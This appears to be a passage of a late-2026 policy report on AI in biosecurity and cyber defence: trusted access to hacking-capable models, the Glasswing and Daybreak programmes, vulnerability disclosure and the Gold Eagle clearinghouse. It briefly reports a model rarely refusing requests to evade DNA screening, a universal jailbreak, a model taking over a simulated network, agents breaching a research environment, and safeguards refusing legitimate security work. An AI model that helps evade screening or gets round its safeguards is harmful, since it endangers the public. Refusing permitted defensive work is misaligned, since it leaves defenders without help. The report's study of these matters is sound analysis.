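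Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first developers in Rosalind Biodefense, screens DNA according to what the sequence would do, which should help it recognise dangerous designs that don't closely resemble a known pathogen. Its chief scientist, Gary Abel, said at the launch that the company would test GPT-Rosalind for analysing sequences and writing threat assessments.

A model could also help a customer get around screening, so testers check whether it refuses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of the model rarely refused requests to help evade screening when OpenAI turned off the separate biological classifiers. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers were already blocking these requests. But if OpenAI had released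 the early version, the public would have depended on the classifiers alone.

US government requirements for DNA buyers and suppliers are less clear. A 2024 framework required researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days (Executive Order 14292), and that July his AI Action Plan proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers.

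The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* supports a shared database, because no single supplier sees everything a customer buys. The centre suggests that NIST could accredit an outside organisation to run it, so that suppliers could not inspect each other's orders. The database would probably need funding from Congress. It is unclear whether either the new framework or the database is in operation. A rule tied to federal research money would also not cover buyers who receive none. The Belfer Center warns that attackers could exploit weak suppliers.

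The American cooperation that clearly exists is therefore fairly narrow. CAISI can test models for biological risks under its voluntary agreements, and national laboratories such as Livermore work with OpenAI on defence. The US has announced nothing like Britain's lab, in which several AI companies support one organisation dedicated to biological defence.

### Who sets the lab's agenda

There is a good case for a public laboratory with company backing. A vaccine for a pathogen that may never appear has few paying customers, so companies have little reason to develop one. The government can pay for the work and provide disease data, while AI companies can provide models that nobody else has. The laboratory would also give developers more evidence of which safeguards get in the way of useful research than they can get from individual biologists' complaints.

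Donors could influence what the lab studies without giving it any instructions. Credits make computing cheap for the lab but don't lower its other costs, so its managers will be tempted to choose projects that need a lot of computing. Better masks or cleaner indoor air might save more lives in an outbreak, and OpenAI's biodefence plan supports work on both, but the lab can't use computing credits to buy air filters.

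The lab has a more direct conflict of interest over AI-designed medicines. It will advise on their regulation while working with DeepMind, whose sister company Isomorphic Labs uses AI to design drugs, and with OpenAI, which sells GPT-Rosalind for drug discovery. Both would gain from lenient rules. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The government also has commercial aims. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the October package partly as a way to help British AI firms grow, and Basecamp is one of them.

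Having rival donors gives the lab some protection, since it could turn to Anthropic if OpenAI tried to interfere, or vice versa. The government also provides all the cash announced so far. Even if the lab used few of the credits, Britain would still have a well-funded biosecurity laboratory with access to restricted models, so the project seems worth the risk of some donor influence.

The size of that risk depends on rules the government hasn't announced. A scientific advisory committee will draw its members from universities, industry and the charitable sector, but the Cabinet Office has yet to say who will appoint them, whether the donors' employees can join, or whether the lab must follow the committee's advice. Stan notes that the announcement also named no director, site or start date, and didn't say how many years the £100 million has to last. It is also unclear who will own the lab's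 discoveries, what the donors will learn about its work, and how much notice they must give before withdrawing access. The government could answer several of these questions by publishing its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, with any security details removed.

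## Giving defenders early access to models that can hack

Trusted access is much more widespread in cyber defence than in biology. AI companies give selected defenders a model that can hack before the public gets it, or a version with fewer safeguards than the public's. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The ability that lets a model find flaws for an attacker also lets it find them for a defender.
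2. Attackers will soon have this ability from some source, whatever any one company does.
3. Defenders who get it first can repair the most important systems.
4. Their head start will last long enough for the repairs to matter.

Giving defenders early access to a model that can hack makes sense only if attackers will eventually get the same ability, since otherwise the company could keep the model to itself. Defenders also need enough time to repair their systems, or early access would give them little more than a list of their own weaknesses. Most of the public evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026.

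### Who got Mythos Preview, and on what terms

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model, though built for general use, was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners that got access, including the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Organisations could not apply, and WaveSpeed, a vendor's blog, quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying there was "no self-serve sign-up".

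Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source projects. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share lessons with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

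On June 2 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose partners because a successful attack on each one's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

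Choosing partners whose software is widely used makes sense, because one repair protects everyone who installs it. But this approach favours organisations that write software over the far larger number that only run it.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills

Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws. The attacker then has to develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to do something the software's owner didn't intend, while the defender has to write a fix. So the first premise is only partly true, and how far it holds depends on which of these skills has improved.

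*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on the two skills separately. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had called its equal, was about three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had relied on results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and several of the older benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models.

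UK AISI's tests also support the claim of a real jump in hacking ability. Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in these tests, although the network had no active defenders.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch found that serious published vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Epoch also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence, since recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in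 a large program.

Skill at exploiting flaws helps defenders indirectly, because a model that can attack a suspected flaw can check whether it is real. This saves people from investigating false alarms. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, considered Mythos Preview's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, made a similar point in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), and added that the model scans code much faster.

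Epoch's findings therefore support keeping Mythos Preview from the public more strongly than they support the idea that defenders needed this particular model. Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion, since in three weeks customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code.

### How soon attackers catch up

The second premise has good support. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking. If that is right, one should have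 matched the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that several companies released open-weight models with hacking abilities in the months after OpenAI began restricting its own.

Attackers may also need less expertise. An unnamed person quoted by Insurance Journal said Mythos found more than earlier models even with weaker instructions from the user.

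Sceptics reply that the public release of GPT-5.5 led to no catastrophe. That counts against the most alarming predictions. But the public version has safeguards against hacking requests, so we can't tell from its record what people would do with an equally capable model without them.

A better objection is that the companies making this forecast are also making it come true. Anthropic can't stop hacking ability from spreading by holding back one model, but the leading developers together largely determine how quickly it spreads. They treat the date when attackers will have this ability as outside their control, even though it depends partly on their own decisions.

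### What the partners found and how much they repaired

Anthropic's May 22 progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers two efforts. In the first, partners searched their own software and found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gives no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

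In the second, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures for high and critical vulnerabilities show how quickly the numbers fall:

| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic staff | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
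| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include 175 that Anthropic sent without checking them first, because the maintainers preferred it that way.

Mythos Preview was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity. Of the flaws checked so far, 62.4% were confirmed as real and serious. If that share holds for the rest, about 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws are real and serious. Maintainers had patched 75. Even if they did all of that work in the six and a half weeks after the launch, they would need about six and a half years to patch 3,900 at that pace. The pace will surely have risen, since most of the reports were recent and Anthropic was probably missing some patches made quietly. But some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

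The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts flaws of every severity and finds that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%. It also says that less than 1% of everything Glasswing found had been patched. That figure is misleading, because it seems to divide the number of patches in open-source projects by the 10,000 flaws that partners found in their own software.

The security expert Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expects people to trust figures it won't support with details. He also rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The security company VulnCheck searched the public register of vulnerabilities and found 40 credited to Anthropic's researchers, but only one explicitly credited to Glasswing.

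Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws. For many of them, it has published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Once Anthropic releases a description, anyone can check that it matches the hash. This will eventually prove that Anthropic had found those flaws when it said it had, but not that its totals were right.

The third premise holds best where the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code and employs people to fix it, as Mozilla does. It holds much less well for open-source software that depends on volunteers.

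### Whether the head start is long enough

Anthropic reports that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because the figure may cover only bugs that maintainers have already patched. That would leave out the slow ones, and 455 of the 530 bugs were still unpatched. Users then have to install the patch, which can take much longer.

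By convention, researchers give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, to the public on June 9, 63 days after it announced Glasswing. A maintainer who received a report on the day of the announcement would still have had almost four weeks left. A week before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release.

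Defenders' head start lasted about two weeks if GPT-5.5 was good enough for attackers, and perhaps four to seven months if attackers had to wait for an open-weight model. A browser maker can find and fix many vulnerabilities in four months and distribute the fixes, because browsers update themselves. But the operator of a water plant may be unable to install fixes until it can shut down its equipment.

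The benefits also reach few organisations directly. Anthropic had about 200 partners in June, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the original scheme limited Mythos to a few major technology companies. A joint industry report quoted by CyberScoop said organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, as attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

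Organisations without early access can still do a good deal to protect themselves. In response to its own results, AISI recommended regular updates, strict control over who can log in to what, sensible security settings and thorough record-keeping. None of this requires Mythos, and most of it helps even against flaws that nobody has reported. These measures would probably help a badly protected organisation more than early access to a model would.

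Early access seems worthwhile despite these weaknesses. Attackers could no longer use any of the serious flaws that Mozilla fixed in April against people who had updated Firefox, whichever model the attackers had. But the head start protects only some systems, and the companies' talk of a lasting advantage for defenders goes well beyond the evidence so far.

### OpenAI's trusted access programme

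OpenAI aimed to admit more people than Anthropic had. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, originally combined identity checks with an invitation-only level for researchers who needed more permissive models. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, the OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI still limited the most permissive model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers at first.

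Trusted access mostly gives users fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with two requests. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code demonstrating a published vulnerability, but the same model with trusted access wrote it. When asked to try the code on a live target, GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered a safer check instead, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the request. OpenAI said it didn't intend this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only to refuse fewer requests.

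OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. By September 2026 it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. Anthropic moved towards a similar approach on October 6, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program and replaced a single level of access with three. It put existing Glasswing members in the top level.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
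|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches |
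| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits, specialised cyber models |

Anthropic and OpenAI both check applicants' identities and ask them to describe their work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires individuals to show a government photo ID and sometimes to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants must confirm that they run background checks and show evidence such as professional certifications or credit for a published vulnerability. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. It says no purchase or contract guarantees approval.

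These checks would deter casual criminals, but a patient attacker could pass them with a genuine passport and a plausible job. Anthropic therefore keeps the data of most people it admits to look for misuse. It also bans some activities at every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

A company can also shut out genuine defenders by mistake. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, says that five researchers lost their trusted access in August 2026. OpenAI told one of them that "this was an issue on our end" and asked those affected to verify their identities again. The loss of access looked like a crackdown because OpenAI paused some of its training over security fears in the same week. On this evidence it was an error, but the researchers still had to wait for OpenAI to correct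 it.

### One model, two versions

Since June, Anthropic has sold the same underlying model as both Fable, which anyone can use, and Mythos, which requires approval. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, Fable 5.1 refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and life science or hands them to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos 5.1 relaxes those safeguards for vetted users.

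The split lets ordinary customers use a very capable model for everything else, but it also inconveniences some defenders. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was being deliberately conservative at launch, so Fable 5 might refuse some legitimate security work.

The arrangement changes what protects defenders' head start. In April, an attacker would have had to steal Mythos Preview or take over a partner's account. Now the public has access to the model, and only the safeguards on Fable prevent an attacker from using its hacking ability. A universal jailbreak would give an attacker most of the ability that Anthropic otherwise reserves for people it has vetted, which is why the jailbreak reported in June led the US government to suspend both versions.

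Anthropic's biology safeguards still apply to users approved for its cyber access tiers, so a bank's security team can't use that access to get restricted help with pathogens.

### The open letter of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter about the threat of AI-enabled attacks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) puts the number at more than 150 and describes the letter as a call for collective action to use the "defender's window", the period before attackers catch up. It mentions no promise by the signatories to give more defenders access, pay for repairs or delay a release. Delaying releases would be the most direct way for AI developers to extend that period.

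A week later, OpenAI alone made a specific commitment. It promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, which it aims to see used within six months. The support is for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States, including water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. It is worth ten times Glasswing's original credits and goes to many of the people Glasswing missed. But much of it is access to OpenAI's own products, and a small utility that can't spare anyone to install patches will have trouble using it, especially within six months.

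### Who chooses the defenders

AI companies make most of these choices themselves. They have some claim to do so, since they know their models best and can watch for misuse. But Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that some of those chosen had business ties to it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all launch partners, sell access to Claude through their cloud services, though so many people use their software that any sensible selection would have included them. It is harder to be confident that business ties played no part when Anthropic accepts one company and turns down its competitor.

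A rural hospital could not have joined Glasswing in April, because an attack on it wouldn't affect 100 million people. By October it could apply for Defense Access, with a target of two days for a decision. Getting in is now easier than the work that follows. The hospital has to confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and replaces its access keys every week. The requirements get stricter from December 15. The hospital then needs someone who can act on what the model finds, and it often can't fix the flaws itself because other companies wrote the software it runs.

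The hospital would probably do better with help from an intermediary. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models on behalf of customers, who get only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies, including public hospitals. The pilot starts with public-sector and water-system defenders, so hospitals may have to wait, and private hospitals would need another way to get help.

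A foreign ally's power grid has a stronger claim to access because of its reach, but whether it gets access depends on politics as well as on the company. In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, some of them in the energy sector. OpenAI is working through Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, so Ukrainian officials can presumably help decide which operators need it most. That seems better than leaving the choice to OpenAI.

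A foreign grid operator could apply for Anthropic's Defense Access like anyone else. To test its most critical systems with the fewest safeguards, it would need Specialized Access, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, after the June suspension the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations once the government approved. An ally that relied on Mythos to protect its grid would therefore need a backup model, just as Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab would.

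Independent researchers may be the hardest case, because a company can't easily tell whether a stranger with hacking skills is honest. Anthropic is now surprisingly open to them, offering individuals Mythos 5.2 through Defense Access based on identity checks and a description of their work. OpenAI admits individuals to Blue, but Blue members who use GPT-6.2 Astra get the same safeguards as the public. Neither company lets individuals apply for its tier for developing exploits, although maintainers swamped with poor bug reports would have good reason to want a working exploit as proof that a flaw is real.

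Requiring applicants to have an employer is a crude test of honesty, but it gives the AI company someone to hold responsible. A fairer rule would accept either an employer or a record of reporting flaws responsibly, which Anthropic already counts in favour of security firms. Researchers rejected by Anthropic can reapply to it after seven days. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best place to run work like Glasswing. Such a body, with no products to sell to applicants, could hear appeals from those who are rejected.

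## Reporting and fixing the software flaws that AI finds

Project Glasswing's partners found serious flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. Most of the work of making software safer comes after a flaw is found, and in July 2026 the US government set up a clearinghouse to help organise that work.

### From discovery to installation

Researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maintainer privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish the details. Publishing at once would alert attackers before users could protect themselves, but a slow company would have little reason to fix the flaw if the details were never published.

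Suppose a researcher asks a model to audit a free program that opens compressed files. The model reports a flaw that would let a malicious file take over the computer. The researcher must then check that the flaw is real, and a model can do much of this by writing an exploit and trying it on a test machine. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive in August 2026 that concern about false reports was "probably a bit outdated". About nine in ten of the Glasswing flaws that people checked were real, which supports his view.

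Next, the researcher contacts the maintainer. If the maintainer has a history of threatening people who report flaws, the researcher can ask a coordinator to act as a neutral third party or to pass the report on anonymously, according to *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* by CERT/CC, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC often acts as the coordinator itself, and is most useful when dozens of companies have copied the same code into their products, because they all need time to prepare a fix. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency tries to publish at the same time as the affected companies and the person who reported the flaw.

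A model can draft the patch, but the maintainer has to check that it fixes the flaw without breaking the products that rely on the program. Volunteer maintainers fall behind on this checking.

When the patch is ready, the flaw gets a numbered entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a public list of flaws. AI is straining the catalogue too. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reports that CISA published a plan for better data in September as the number of entries surged. Experts were sceptical, partly because the plan didn't address software identifiers, the standard product names that let an operator's tools match an entry to the software the operator runs. CISA also hadn't released the baseline figures needed to judge whether the data improved. Geller (2026), in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization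 approach*, reports that the agency also ended its weekly roundups of new flaws in September to concentrate on helping companies pick out the important ones.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because they can use it to work out the flaw it fixes. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. It also cites the security company Mandiant, which said in March that patches came out an average of seven days after exploits. That average presumably covers only exploited flaws, which are a small share of the total.

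Finally, users have to install the patch. AI helps least here, since a hospital still has to test the update and find a time when it can take the equipment out of use.

### Why ranking matters more than finding

In a hypothetical case, AI tools confirm 500 software flaws a week and maintainers repair 100, so the backlog grows by 400 a week and reaches 4,000 after ten weeks. If better tools confirmed 1,000 a week and maintainers still repaired only 100, the backlog would reach 9,000 in the same time.

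Now suppose that 25 of each week's 500 flaws are dangerous and the rest are minor. Over ten weeks the tools find 250 dangerous flaws. How many remain depends mostly on the order in which maintainers work:

| How maintainers work | Dangerous flaws left after ten weeks |
|---|---|
| 100 repairs a week, in no particular order | About 200 |
| 200 repairs a week, in no particular order | About 150 |
| 100 repairs a week, after a ranking that spots 80% of the dangerous flaws | About 42 |
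| 100 repairs a week, after a perfect ranking | None |

A fairly good ranking helps far more than doubling the number of repairs does, even though the total backlog in the third case is still 4,000.

Ranking flaws is difficult, though. Mythos Preview often overrated the severity of what it found. People can also underrate flaws, and the two that CAISI used to attack ChatGPT Agent had looked useless. A good ranking depends on where the software runs and what attackers want, and governments know more about both than most maintainers do.

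### The PHP leak

Coordinated disclosure also depends on people keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were released. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

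A rumour of this kind is more useful to attackers than it used to be. Someone who hears that PHP has a critical flaw can now have a model search the code for it, much as the researchers did, instead of doing the long search themselves.

The early damage seems to have been small. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation. But five days is a short time, and any site that hasn't installed the fixes is still exposed.

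The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. Suppose each person who hears about a flaw has an independent 1% chance of letting it slip. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 5% for five people and 39% for fifty. Any scheme that brings in more people to coordinate repairs has to accept some of this risk.

### Gold Eagle

The US clearinghouse is called Gold Eagle, and the White House announced it on July 14, 2026. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury secretary to form it in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. It has four main tasks:

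- coordinate searches for flaws, so that different teams don't all scan the same code
- find flaws and confirm that they are real
- coordinate repairs and decide which should come first
- help distribute the patches

Reports come in through VINCE, an existing platform that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. Anyone can submit one, according to Cybersecurity Dive's article on the launch. Automated tools, including AI, analyse and rank the reports, and CERT/CC then decides whether to coordinate a disclosure. A White House official said a team of industry and government engineers would help rank and fix the flaws, according to CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). The government also plans to use closed models such as Mythos to search for flaws.

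Gold Eagle adds to the existing routes for reporting flaws. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) quotes CISA's advice to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure, and notes that companies under attack should still report incidents through the usual channels.

The government hasn't named the companies taking part. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) mentions only "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies". Anthropic has said it would participate. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), Reuters understood the open-source partners to include developers of open AI models. Other reports describe them as makers of open-source software in general.

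The executive order describes a "voluntary collaboration" and gives the Gold Eagle clearinghouse no power to demand a report, make a maintainer write a patch or make a hospital install one. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch their systems, but it already had that power. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does require some reporting, and TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* says those rules have applied since September 11, 2026. They cover severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, so they normally wouldn't cover a flaw that a model has found but nobody has exploited.

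The launch statement also leaves out who runs the clearinghouse day to day, who may read about an unrepaired flaw, and how the government will protect that information. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that administrators were still building a system to share details of flaws without leaking them, although Gold Eagle was already taking reports. Finishing that system first would have been more prudent.

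Companies also have legal worries. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, points out in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there is little detail on how the law would protect a company that voluntarily reports a flaw, particularly one with no fix. The government is relying on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress has lately renewed for only a few months at a time.

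### What experts expect from it

A month after the launch, several security experts told Cybersecurity Dive that they doubted Gold Eagle could do much of what the government had promised. "There's no need for the government to step in here," said Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security company Corridor. Industry has its own schemes for coordinating repairs, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. Stamos would rather rebuild CISA. Congress had already given the agency the job of raising awareness of flaws, but it has lost staff and partnerships under President Trump.

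Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on disclosure, doubts that the clearinghouse can prevent duplicate searches, because researchers around the world will scan whatever they like and report directly to maintainers. She thinks it could more realistically stop government agencies from duplicating each other's work. She also says CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could sit unread for weeks or months, which would move the backlog from the maintainers to the clearinghouse.

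Putting the Treasury in charge makes some sense because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. But maintainers and researchers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA, and Moussouris says the Treasury has no such relationships. She also warns that hackers who broke into a central store of unfixed flaws would find them all in one place.

The same experts also see some benefits. Moussouris says a clearinghouse that checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable "if it is executed well". Lorenc thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Officials know which industries criminals and foreign spies are targeting, so they can help maintainers choose what to fix first. They can also advise operators who can't patch an old industrial system on other ways to protect it.

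Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell software security, and Lorenc's company runs one of the parallel schemes, so they have some interest in keeping the government's role small. But they seem right that Gold Eagle will add little to the search for flaws. It could add much more to ranking them, because private schemes mostly lack intelligence about attackers.

There is little evidence yet of whether Gold Eagle has helped. Moussouris urged officials to set a baseline at the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". By early December 2026 the government seemed to have published no figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle had received, how many of them maintainers had repaired, or how long the repairs took. The White House said in July that the clearinghouse had begun to take in and rank reports, but that doesn't show that any system became safer.

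### Agencies that may want to use the flaw

The Department of War helps manage Gold Eagle, according to Wiley, and the NSA is part of that department. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, sometimes through flaws that the manufacturers don't know about. A foreign ministry and an American hospital may use the same model of router, so a patch that protects the hospital would also protect the ministry.

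This creates a conflict of interest. A company reports a flaw to get it fixed, but an intelligence agency that reads the report may want to use the flaw. The agency could do so without delaying the fix, because most users may not install the patch for weeks. There is no public evidence that anyone has used Gold Eagle's reports in this way, but the concern predates Gold Eagle. Bloomberg reported in 2013 that Microsoft gave US intelligence agencies details of bugs before releasing fixes. The NSA is also named on CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which advises organisations on how to handle researchers' reports and came out the day after Gold Eagle's launch.

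An agency that keeps a flaw secret also risks someone else finding or stealing it. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published a hacking tool, taken from the NSA, that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the tool and disrupted hospitals across England.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

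The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in 2017. Under the charter, an agency submits a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. The NSA runs the secretariat, which passes the submission to the other agencies. A board then considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how valuable it is for intelligence. The board includes the Treasury, the Commerce Department, Homeland Security, the CIA and the Pentagon.

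If the members can't agree, they vote. If they choose disclosure, an agency tells the software's maker about the flaw, within seven business days if possible. They reconsider any decision to keep a flaw secret each year. The charter favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

It is unclear how far this process covers flaws that AI companies supply. The charter's statement of purpose is broad enough to include any unknown flaw that the government learns about, but its statement of policy concerns flaws that the government discovers. Much probably depends on how officials came to know:

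- If officials find a flaw themselves with a company's model, they should submit it like any other.
- If a company reports a flaw through VINCE, the report is already meant for the maintainer, so the board has nothing to decide unless an agency tries to hold it back.
- If a company confides a flaw to an intelligence agency, the position is much less certain, because the charter accepts that agreements with private partners may limit what the government can disclose.

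Executive Order 14409 provides for nondisclosure terms when a company gives the government access to a covered frontier model. Those terms are meant to protect the company, but they might also affect how officials report a software flaw they find while using the model.

The process may also be too slow. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through it in 2023, including ten that it had previously kept secret. The public figures don't include the number it was still keeping secret. A board that meets about once a month could manage a few dozen cases a year, but Glasswing's partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first month.

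Companies could avoid most of these problems by telling the maintainer at least as early as they tell the government. An agency can't keep a flaw secret from a maintainer who already knows about it. But the agency could still exploit the flaw before users installed the patch, so Gold Eagle would also need a rule that kept its reports away from the people who break into foreign systems.

### Two disclosures about encryption

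Telling the maintainer first is harder when the weakness is in an encryption algorithm. Thousands of organisations may have built it into their products, and replacing it everywhere takes years. In late 2026 AI companies disclosed two sets of discoveries about encryption, one publicly and one privately.

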